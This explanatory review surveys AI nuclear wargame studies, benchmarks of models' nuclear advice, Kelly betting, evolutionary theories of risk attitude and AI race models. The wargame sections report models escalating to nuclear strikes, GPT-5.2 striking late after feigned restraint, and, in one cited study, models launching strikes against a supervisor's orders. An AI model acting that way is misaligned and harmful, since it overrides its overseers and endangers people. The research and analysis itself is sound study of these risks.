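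The figures for all-out war need more correction because GPT-5.2 never chose it. It chose 950 in one game and 725 in another, and accidents raised both to 1000, whereas Gemini's single case was deliberate. A critical LessWrong forum post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only make a move more violent and that Payne's totals include the results as the models' own behaviour. Payne does report both accidents, but the objection may also apply to the other columns, since 18 of the 21 games had at least one accident and a single accident can move a model past a threshold.

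No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing, which Payne finds alarming. The rules explain part of this, because a concession could only widen the gap in severity and lose more territory. Nuclear moves also rarely made a rival back down. After a move of 450 or more, the rival de-escalated 18% of the time by one of Payne's counts and 14% by another.

### Patience and deadlines

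Nine games were open-ended, with a distant limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 mostly announced mild moves and then made them. It reached level 450 on the escalation ladder in only one of six appearances. Its rivals learned that they could safely escalate further, and it lost all four games against them. Holding back while behind never improved its position. Claude, which won all six of its games, did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of the ladder. At higher levels, it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases.

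Restraint lasted when both sides practised it. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for all 40 turns, neither side went beyond a nuclear signal, and the two finished about half a point apart. Claude's game against itself, by contrast, ended in a knockout on turn seven. GPT-5.2 was like a dove in the hawk–dove game, safe with its own kind but easy for others to exploit.

With a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached 450 in all eight of its appearances and won six of them. The median of its most severe moves rose from 175 to 900, while Claude's stayed near 850. In a contest over mineral rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", made a limited nuclear strike and won. In a 12-turn standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled threats as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities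 and won by a knockout. Gemini made a similar mistake in a game about the survival of its regime. It expected a conventional attack after 18 turns of restraint from GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack.

GPT-5.2 won by holding back and then striking late. It never won a game in which it held back to the end. A late strike could work for two reasons. A rival that expects a mild move may choose a mild one itself, and so lose more territory when the strike comes. A rival with no turns left also can't respond. The second advantage would help even an agent with no reputation for restraint, and the games don't show how much each contributed.

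Payne writes that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint. On the decisive turn of the regime-survival game, though, it announced a strike of 725 and chose exactly that, although Gemini couldn't see the announcement in time.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the deadline. GPT-5.2 played only twelve games against rivals, and if its six wins had fallen at random among them, all six would have been in deadline games about 3% of the time. A bigger problem is that the deadline games also had different stories. One prompt told both leaders that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Another told them to consider all options, including nuclear ones, because defeat would destroy their country's independence. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. An appendix mentions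 earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 still held back. This suggests that the deadline itself matters, but Payne doesn't say how many of those rounds there were.

The first-strike scenario is the closest of the seven to the striking game in the previous section, since its prompt raises each side's estimated probability of an attack above almost any strike threshold. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, launched an all-out nuclear war on turn four because it thought its chance to strike first was disappearing. Claude, playing against Gemini, doubted the intelligence reports and opened by returning its forces to the starting lines instead of striking first. Gemini de-escalated in response, and Claude later built up pressure and won, even though the game had a deadline.

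Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's caution comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers human raters prefer. On this account, the training created a high threshold for violence, which the model can cross when its position is desperate enough. Payne can't check this without access to OpenAI's training records.

### Changing the instructions

A 2024 wargame by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues offers some support for that explanation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises and partly repeats it. Eight simulated nations, all run by the same model, chose from 27 actions over 14 days. Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three starting situations, and every model escalated early on. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human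 feedback.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation and that nuclear strikes were rare. It also describes later tests on 12 newer models, in which better reasoning did not remove the danger and some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

Elbaum and Panter tested whether an ordinary user could reduce the escalation. They used a small model, Mistral-7B, and scored each nation's actions from −2 for peace moves to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average score with the standard set-up was 6.37. One change was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. They made each change in the table separately, starting from the standard set-up.

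| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%. Elbaum and Panter ran each version ten times on a single model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. They also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the extra restraint made those objectives harder to achieve. In Payne's game, a model with the de-escalation prompt might have lost more often.

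A change of goal can instead lead AI players to escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute and let them set their own agendas. The players found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

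League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives, rather than the models' disposition, cause escalation. They contrast this with *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), which blames training texts full of coercion and deterrence theory. League and Dawson say they ran each version too few times to tell which explanation is right. Payne's results suggest that an objective alone isn't enough to cause escalation, since GPT-5.2 also had territory to defend in the open-ended games and gave it up.

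### The language of the prompt

The language a model reasons in can affect its restraint. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country in the last round of a ten-round contest. Only that country has nuclear weapons, and using them destroys the rival and wins immediately, with no risk of retaliation. A launch is therefore aggression rather than preemption. The prompt never mentions civilians or morality. Touchent asked each question 30 times in each of four languages, and the table shows how often four of the models recommended a launch in English and in Japanese.

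| | Losing (English / Japanese) | Level (English / Japanese) | Winning anyway (English / Japanese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

Using Japanese changed the behavior of only some of the models that already hesitated in English. Other languages could also remove restraint. Gemini Pro launched every time in French and Portuguese, even when it was already winning.

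Touchent then told Claude Sonnet, in the winning position, which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. The language of the prompt mattered less, since with a Japanese prompt and English reasoning it still launched 80% of the time. But the instruction to reason in English had itself raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, about as large an effect as switching the reasoning to Japanese.

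Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 cases where its English reasoning used moral words, and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent notes that this doesn't prove the moral reasoning caused the restraint, because the model produces the reasoning and the decision together.

### Asking the same question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured how stable such answers are. They started with 151 scenarios written by experts, about half of them crises in which a state must decide how far to escalate. They changed the country and added sentences about the danger to produce 9,514 prompts, then ran each prompt five times on each of eight models.

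In the crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency didn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model in the crises, chose nuclear use more often than any other model. It also chose no escalation most often.

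The models' answers also depended on which country they advised. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the differences may be appropriate. Sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect, adding at most 8 percentage points.

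GPT-5.2 was tested in Payne's games, Touchent's test and the benchmark. It reached 450 in one of six appearances in Payne's open-ended games and in all eight appearances in the games with a deadline. It launched at least 93% of the time in Touchent's final round, but recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers to the benchmark's crises. The three tests differ in too many ways to identify a single cause, but the high figures come from contests in which the model was running out of turns and had a score to win. The benchmark asks only for advice and gives the model nothing to win. This contrast is consistent with League and Dawson's emphasis on objectives.

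### Acting a part

All of these models were playing roles, some of which came with a personality. Payne's prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. When Gemini boasted in that role that its unpredictability was a tool, it may have been following the prompt. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in each. The prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between models, but it could still have made all of them more aggressive.

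Nothing real was at stake in the games either. With human players, this would be a reason to expect more caution in a real crisis. But a language model advising a real general would have no more to lose than it does in a game, although it might behave differently if it believed the crisis was real. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University, who suggests that models may not understand stakes as humans do. Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that such systems already advise human strategists.

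These games show how agents behave in a contest, but not which kind of agent would spread, because nobody copied the winners or retired the losers. If people did copy the winners, the result would depend on the contests they used. Claude won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three with a deadline. On that small record, Claude would spread if fewer than half of their contests had deadlines, and GPT-5.2 would if more than half did. A buyer who wanted the model least likely to cross the nuclear threshold in open-ended games would choose GPT-5.2, even though it lost every such game against a rival.

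## Which attitude to risk accumulates the most wealth

Selection can also work through wealth. An agent that wins a bet has more to stake on the next one, so its share of total wealth can grow without anyone copying it. If fitness means wealth, competition becomes repeated investment, and the attitude to risk with the highest average return is not the one that does best.

### The Kelly rule

Suppose an agent can bet again and again on an event that has a 60% chance of happening. The bet is at even odds, so a win pays as much as the agent staked and a loss costs it the stake. If the agent stakes a fraction f of its wealth every round, then W wins and L losses multiply its wealth by

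(1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

Over many rounds, wins approach 60% of the total. The logarithm of the agent's wealth therefore grows by an average of

G = 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f)

per round. G is highest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. More generally, an agent with a probability q of winning at even odds should stake 2q − 1 of its wealth, and nothing if q is below one half. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, derived this rule for a gambler who receives results over a private but unreliable wire while he can still bet at the old odds.

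The table shows what happens to an agent that starts with 1. A typical run has exactly 60 wins in 100 rounds.

| Share of wealth staked | Typical growth per round | Wealth after 100 rounds, typical run | Wealth after 100 rounds, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 7.5 | 51 |
| 40% | −0.2% | 0.8 | 2,200 |
| 100% | Ruin | 0 | 83 million |

The last two columns differ so much because a few lucky runs dominate the average. A risk-neutral agent stakes everything, since each unit it stakes returns 1.2 on average. After ten rounds it has a 0.6% chance of holding 1,024 times its starting wealth and a 99.4% chance of holding nothing. If it never stops betting, it goes broke with probability one.

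Kelly's argument relies on gains multiplying from round to round, so that their logarithms add up and the sum becomes predictable over many rounds. It doesn't depend on how much the gambler values money. An agent with the utility function u(x) = log x makes the same choices, but because of how it values money. Kelly showed that his gambler eventually gets ahead of anyone who stakes a different constant fraction, and stays ahead. He didn't prove the same for rivals who vary their stakes over time, and he accepted that the best choice could be different in a game with a fixed number of bets.

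The agent must also be able to reinvest its winnings. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. He should choose the bet with the highest average return each week, and he will almost surely finish ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. The same applies to a purchasing agent with a fixed weekly budget. A trading agent that can reinvest its profits would do better with the Kelly rule.

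An agent that follows the Kelly rule never stakes everything unless it is certain to win. It would therefore refuse to strike a rival if doing so might cost it all its wealth, however good the odds, as long as holding back was safe. If the rival's attack could also ruin the agent, the rule would no longer guarantee restraint.

### Relative and absolute risk aversion

Log utility belongs to a family of utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA:

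u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log x if γ = 1

The coefficient γ equals −x·u″(x)/u′(x), the Arrow–Pratt coefficient multiplied by wealth. An agent with γ = 0 is risk-neutral, and a higher γ means more risk aversion. In the 60% bet, a CRRA agent stakes the same fraction of its wealth however rich it is.

The square-root agent from the earlier sections (γ = 0.5) is risk-averse, but it stakes 38% of its wealth, nearly twice what the Kelly rule recommends, and its wealth typically grows by only 0.1% a round. An agent with γ = 2 stakes 10% and grows by 1.5%, and one with γ = 4 stakes 5% and grows by 0.9%. Too much caution therefore slows growth less than too little. Halving the Kelly stake cuts growth by about a quarter, while doubling it eliminates growth.

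The other common family has constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

u(x) = −e^(−ax)

A CARA agent has the same Arrow–Pratt coefficient, a, at every level of wealth. The formula with β in the section on striking first is the certainty equivalent of a CARA agent with a = −β. A CARA agent stakes a fixed amount of money, which in the 60% bet is about 0.2/a. If a is 0.01, the agent stakes about 20 whether it has 100 or 10,000.

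The CARA agent's wealth therefore grows by addition, while a Kelly bettor's grows by multiplication. If both start with 100, a typical run of 300 rounds leaves the CARA agent with about 1,300 and the Kelly bettor with about 42,000. The CARA agent also has about a 13% chance of going broke at some point, because it doesn't reduce its stake after losses. A proposal discussed near the end would nonetheless give AI agents CARA utility.

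### Which traders a market selects

Kelly's gambler takes the odds as given, but in a market the odds are prices, which depend on what everyone else buys. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys research on which traders end up with the wealth.

Suppose one asset pays out if an event happens, another pays out if it doesn't, and the event has a 60% chance. The Kelly rule is to divide an investment in proportion to the true probabilities, with 60% in the first asset and 40% in the second. A bolder rival puts 80% in the first and 20% in the second. Whatever the prices are, the ratio of the Kelly trader's wealth to its rival's falls by a quarter when the event happens and doubles when it doesn't. The Kelly trader does worse than its rival in most rounds, but the ratio typically grows by about 11% a round.

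Blume and Easley proved a general version of this result in 1992. If a single trader uses the rule with the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, it eventually owns all the wealth. A trader meets this condition if it invests according to the true probabilities and saves at least as large a share of its wealth as anyone else. A patient trader with log utility and correct beliefs does both. Other traders may be rational, in that they maximize their own expected utility, and still lose all their wealth to a trader that isn't rational.

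The condition about saving matters. If the Kelly trader in the example reinvests 80% of its wealth each round and the bolder one reinvests 90%, the ratio shrinks by about 1% a round, and the worse investor eventually holds nearly all the wealth.

Later work by Sandroni, and by Blume and Easley themselves, let traders choose how much to save, and the advantage of log utility disappeared. This result assumes that traders can bet on every possible event (a complete market) and that total wealth stays within fixed limits. Survival then depends only on patience and accurate beliefs. This is easiest to see when total wealth is constant, because good bets then exist only while traders with mistaken beliefs still have money. Once they have lost it, prices match the true probabilities, and no risk-averse trader with correct beliefs wants to gamble at fair odds. The theorem covers only risk-averse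 traders, so it doesn't imply that risk-neutral or risk-seeking agents survive.

If the economy grows without limit, the shape of the utility function matters again, and traders with a low γ have an advantage. Blume and Easley warn against treating this as a reward for taking risks, since it would also happen in an economy with no risk. A trader with a high γ wants to spend steadily over time, so when it expects to be richer later, it spends more now and saves less.

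In incomplete markets, even traders with correct beliefs can lose their share of the wealth. Over-optimistic traders may push asset prices so high that the accurate ones prefer to spend their money and save too little. Owners can also ruin a business by taking out its profits. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe Dutta and Radner's finding that firms which maximize the expected value of their dividends keep limited reserves, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts them. An AI agent whose owner regularly withdraws its profits could fail in the same way.

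The theorems also assume that traders can work out the best plan for an infinite future. Chen and Huang, in *Risk Preference and Survival Dynamics*, replaced such traders with simulated ones that use genetic algorithms to improve their forecasts and investments by trial and error. They put 40 agents in a market, five of each of eight types, and averaged the results of 100 runs. Over 500 periods, the agents with log utility took almost all the wealth. The square-root agents still had some wealth after 100 periods, but it then declined toward zero. The CARA agents died out, as did agents that followed the capital asset pricing model, a standard theory of how to choose investments.

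In a second experiment, all 55 agents had CRRA utility, with γ ranging from 0 to 1. Within 100 periods, every agent with γ below 0.6 had lost its wealth, while those at 0.9 did as well as the log-utility agents and sometimes better. Chen and Huang conclude that the market favours a γ close to one. However, they tested no CRRA agent with a γ above one, so the experiment shows that agents with too little risk aversion lose their wealth, but not whether agents more risk-averse than log utility would lose theirs too.

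### Independent and shared gambles

If people copy agents, fitness depends on the number of copies, and a type with many copies may be able to spread its risks. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to multiply the number of copies by 3 or by 0.3. If 1,000 copies each take the gamble independently, about 500 become 1,500 and the other 500 become 150. The total grows by about 65%, to 1,650.

If one coin toss determines the outcome for all 1,000 copies, they become either 3,000 or 300. A good round and a bad round, in either order, leave 900, so the type typically shrinks by about 5% a round. Its typical growth factor per round is the ordinary average, (3 + 0.3)/2 = 1.65, when the gambles are independent, and the geometric mean, √(3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.95, when they are shared. A cautious type that reliably grew by 10% a round would lose out to the gamblers if their gambles were independent, but displace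 them if the gambles were shared.

So no single utility function describes the fittest agent's choices across all gambles. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, found that selection favors types that are less averse to independent risks than to shared ones. Such a type may even choose a gamble with worse outcomes if its risks are independent. For example, separate tosses that multiply by 3 or 0.3 produce much faster growth than a single shared toss that multiplies by 3.2 or 0.32, which typically yields only about 1% a round.

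The difference matters for AI because copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, as a later section describes. If a million copies all buy the same shares, they are taking a single gamble. Their risks can still be independent if they make the same kind of choice about unrelated things, such as bids for contracts with different customers.

Independent risks don't protect a group of gamblers if each one keeps its winnings to itself. Suppose 1,000 agents each stake everything on their own 60% bet each round. After ten rounds about six of them survive, with 1,024 times their starting wealth. Together they have more than four times as much as 1,000 Kelly bettors would. After 20 rounds there is about a 4% chance that any of them is left. The group could have kept growing by 20% a round if each winner had divided its money among new agents that bet independently.

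Blume and Easley made this point against DeLong, Shleifer and colleagues, who had argued that reckless traders could prosper as a group even though each was likely to fail. The group's average return is a good guide only if winners keep turning into many separate gamblers. This might happen if customers buy more copies of a successful agent, but not if an owner gives the same agent a larger account.

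The effect of a shared gamble also depends on how much of an agent's fitness is at stake. Fan, Tao and Li (2022), in *Evolutionary rationality of risk preference*, showed that selection favours the option with the highest average when the stakes are small and the one with the highest geometric mean when they are large. If the gamble for 3 or 0.3 applies to only a tenth of a type's fitness, it multiplies the whole by 1.2 or 0.93, and the type typically grows by 5.6% a round, close to the average of 6.5%. Under the Kelly rule, applied here to copies instead of money, the best exposure is about 46% of fitness, which gives typical growth of 14% a round.

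### Populations with several attitudes to risk

An agent may not be able to take just part of a gamble, but a population can if only some of its members gamble. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2023) compares a safe option that leaves each agent with one offspring and a shared gamble that gives everyone who takes it either 4 or 0.25, with equal probability. If everyone plays safe, the population stays the same size. If everyone gambles, it typically doesn't grow over many rounds either, since 4 × 0.25 = 1. If half gamble each round, the population is multiplied by either 2.5 or 0.625, and over many rounds it typically grows by 25% a round.

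Heller and Nehama found a general rule for how many agents should gamble. None should if the gamble's ordinary average is no higher than the safe option's payoff, and all should if its harmonic mean, an average that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, is at least as high as that payoff. Otherwise the population should split. They also found that CRRA agents come close to the best split if their values of γ are spread evenly between 0 and 2. In the example, agents with γ below 1 gamble and those above 1 refuse, so half the population gambles.

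The calculation assumes that the same share of the population gambles in every generation, whichever group did better in the last one. If each attitude to risk is copied exactly, a run of good rounds leaves mostly gamblers, and the next bad round hits nearly everyone. Something therefore has to restore the mix each generation. A developer could do this by releasing a fixed mix of cautious and bold agents with each version, but customers would undo it if they copied the previous year's most successful agents.

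Prices can also sustain a mixture of types, even when risks are independent. *Risk and Evolution* (To, 1995) models agents that either produce one unit of a good for certain or invest in making a different good. In a simple case, the investment yields one unit with 50% probability and nothing otherwise. The agents then trade, and the types that earn more multiply according to the replicator dynamics.

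When few agents invest, the second good is scarce and expensive, so investors earn more than the rest and their numbers grow. As they produce more of it, the price falls. Their numbers stop growing when a unit of the second good is worth exactly two units of the first, because investing and playing safe then earn the same on average. At that price, risk-seeking agents invest and risk-averse agents don't. Neither type displaces the other, because each does better when it is less common. The same is true of hawks and doves, but here the risk-seeking agents don't harm the risk-averse ones.

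### Small populations

A type with only a few copies can die out after a single bad round, even if its gambles are independent and pay well on average. If five copies each have a 10% chance of a large payoff and otherwise get nothing, there is a 59% chance that all five fail. With 500 copies, the chance that all fail is practically zero.

Hintze, Olson and colleagues tested this effect in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (2013), using simulations where each agent gambled once in its life. An agent inherited a probability χ of success, with 1 meaning no risk, and received 1/χ if it succeeded, so the average payoff was 1 for every strategy. In populations of 100, χ averaged 0.69 after 950 generations, compared with the 0.5 that Hintze and colleagues expected if no strategy had an advantage.

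Populations of several thousand showed little or no preference. Larger populations became risk-averse if they consisted of small groups, such as 128 groups of 128 agents, even when many agents moved between groups. Agents preferred safety only if the gamble was also rare and had a large effect on fitness. If many copies of an AI model share each gamble, the model could resemble a very small population in this respect, because the effect depends on how many separate gambles the copies take.

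### Contests for the largest share

So far, caution has done well when agents reinvest, share risks or are few in number. Contests that reward rank can favour gambling, particularly among agents that are behind. *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion* (Lo, Orr and Zhang, 2018) studies an investor that wants the largest possible share of the wealth it and one rival hold together. If the rival follows the Kelly rule, the investor should too. If the rival departs slightly from the rule, an investor with more than half the wealth should depart from it in the same direction, and one with less than half should depart in the opposite direction.

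Suppose that the rival in the 60% bet cautiously stakes 10% of its wealth. An investor that starts with nine-tenths of the total wealth should then stake about 16% to maximize its expected share after one round. One that starts with a tenth should stake about 60%, three times the Kelly stake. The smaller investor's bets hardly change the total, so its share rises and falls almost in proportion to its wealth, and it can act almost as if it were risk-neutral.

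Hopkins (2017) reports a similar pattern in tournaments. Contestants who start poorer than their opponents may accept fair gambles even though they are risk-averse. More unequal prizes make this gambling more common, while more unequal starting wealth makes it less common.

In Robson's *The Evolution of Attitudes to Risk* (1996), wealth lets males raise more offspring and attract more mates. Attracting mates depends on being richer than other males, which leads them to gamble. If they accept any fair bets at all, they accept ones with small losses and large gains, like lottery tickets. The gambling can leave everyone worse off than under some alternative.

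However, a winner-take-all prize doesn't always favour gamblers. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) considers contests in which only the agent with the highest result has offspring. Suppose one type always scores 1, and another scores 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise, which also averages 1. In a contest between two agents, the safe type wins two times out of three, so selection favours it. But a gamble that scores 1.5 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise has the same average and beats the safe type two times out of three. In two-agent contests, selection favours the type that wins more often, and taking a risk can raise or lower the chance of winning.

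In large groups, the winner is usually an agent with an exceptionally good result. If five agents always score 1 and five gamblers might score 2.5, there is an 87% chance that at least one gambler succeeds and wins the contest. For this gamble, groups of five are large enough for the gamblers to take over from any starting mix. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that in sufficiently large groups, selection favours the strategy with the best chance of an extreme result. Their proof assumes that many contests take place at once. If the whole population competes in a single contest, the gamblers' advantage is less certain.

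People who choose AI agents by ranking them may create the same incentive. In a trial with 50 agents that follow the Kelly rule and 50 that stake everything on the 60% bet, all with independent outcomes, there would be a 98% chance that one of the reckless agents is in the lead after five rounds. The chance would fall to 26% after ten rounds and about 0.2% after twenty. A buyer who picks the leader after five rounds would almost certainly choose an agent that is bound to go broke if it keeps betting.

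## A race in which speed brings private risk

Companies that race to develop a technology can often gain speed by skipping safety work. A company that refuses to do so shows restraint. Whether restraint benefits the company depends on how likely an accident is and who suffers when one happens.

### Two earlier models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

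Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The two effects balance at

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If the two teams' enmity fell to 0.5, they would take no risks at all.

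More information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, there is no risk of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

Those teams calculate their best choice. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked instead which kind of developer spreads when developers imitate whoever earns more. In their model, an unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability p. If the race is short and the final prize far outweighs any income along the way, the payoffs per round, in units of the prize, are proportional to these:

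| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

When p is above 1 − 1/s, everyone is better off if all developers are safe than if all are unsafe. But safety is risk-dominant, and so tends to spread, only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is between them, imitation spreads unsafe development even though everyone would be better off if all developers were safe. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer, who then wins.

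Han and colleagues conclude that regulation to slow a short race helps only between the two thresholds. In a long race, steady income matters more than the distant prize, and safe developers usually prevail. Developers in a long race can even be too cautious if accidents are unlikely.

### The rules of the 2026 race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this kind of race into a game for two people. In every round, both players choose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe move takes a player forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. Each round also pays the following amounts to the player choosing the row:

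| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The numbers come from a market worth 4 per round, which the players share in proportion to their speed, and a cost of 1 for safety work. The unsafe move is always better within a single round.

From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player with more steps then wins 100 points, or both get 50 if they tie. But a player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything, including the income from earlier rounds. The probability of a setback is the maximum risk, fixed in advance, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player was unsafe. If the maximum is 60% and the winner made three unsafe moves in nine rounds, the risk is 20%. A player who loses the race never suffers a setback, however many unsafe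 moves it made.

Take a race of nine rounds. Two players who are always safe earn 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, which makes 59 each. A player who is always unsafe against a safe one collects 9 × 2.4 + 100 = 121.6, but keeps it only if there is no setback. Two players who are always unsafe each collect 9 × 2 + 50 = 68, with the same condition. The expected payoffs are:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
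|---|---|---|---|
| Safe player facing a safe one | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe player facing a safe one | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe player facing an unsafe one | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe player facing an unsafe one | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a player does better by playing unsafe whether its rival plays safe or unsafe, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. Above about 13%, both players would prefer both playing safe to both playing unsafe.

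At 60% the race has two equilibria, as the holding and striking game does. A risk-neutral player should choose unsafe play if it thinks its rival is more than 32% likely to do so. At 90% the threshold is 97%, so a player should be almost certain that its rival will play unsafely before doing the same.

Attitudes to risk should matter in this game because unsafe play is a gamble. Risk aversion therefore favours restraint, as it did when a strike could fail. For a player whose utility is the square root of its points, the threshold at 60% rises from 32% to 77%.

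### Players who copy their rivals

So far each player has made the same move in every round. Fernández Domingos and Han add two conditional strategies. A safe starter plays safe in the first round and then copies whatever its rival did in the previous round. An unsafe starter copies its rival too, but begins with an unsafe move. (They call these strategies Conditionally Safe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe.)

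When the two meet, they take turns being unsafe. The unsafe starter is half a step ahead after every odd-numbered round and level with the safe starter after every even-numbered one. If the maximum risk is 60% and the race lasts nine rounds, the unsafe starter wins and expects about 76 points, while the safe starter gets 12.6. If the race lasts eight rounds, they tie and each expects about 43. A race has a 56% chance of ending after an odd number of rounds.

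The next table gives the average payoff to the row strategy over races of all lengths. The first number in each cell is for a maximum risk of 60% and the second for 90%.

| | Always safe | Safe starter | Always unsafe | Unsafe starter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 / 59 | 59 / 59 | 5.4 / 5.4 | 8.6 / 8.6 |
| Safe starter | 59 / 59 | 59 / 59 | 16.6 / 16.6 | 26.6 / 22.4 |
| Always unsafe | 48.6 / 12.2 | 47.4 / 11.8 | 27.2 / 6.8 | 27.2 / 6.8 |
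| Unsafe starter | 101.8 / 97.4 | 61.6 / 46.6 | 27.2 / 6.8 | 27.2 / 6.8 |

Unconditional safety does badly against the unsafe starter, which makes one unsafe move, stays half a step ahead for the rest of the race and wins with very little risk. Mutual unconditional safety is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

Fernández Domingos and Han then let the four strategies compete in a simulated population whose members imitate higher earners and occasionally switch strategies at random. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the main version of this model in *Humans Are More Diverse* and reported that 99.2% of moves were unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, 98.0% at 60% and 1.9% at 90%.

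The payoffs explain this pattern. At 10%, the risk is too small to matter, and players who are always unsafe take over. At 60%, unsafe starters become the most common. They average 61.6 against a safe starter, slightly more than the 59 that safe starters earn against each other. Yet unsafe play hardly declines, because two unsafe starters copy each other's first move for the rest of the race.

At a maximum risk of 90%, an unsafe starter averages only 46.6 points against a safe starter, and safe starters take over. A safe starter also does better against an always-unsafe player than a second always-unsafe player would. After its safe first move, it plays unsafe in every round but stays half a step behind, so it never risks a setback and keeps its 16.6 points. A second always-unsafe player would tie for the prize and expect 6.8 points. The population switches from unsafe to safe starters at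 a maximum risk between about 61% and 65%, so the 60% setting is just below the switch.

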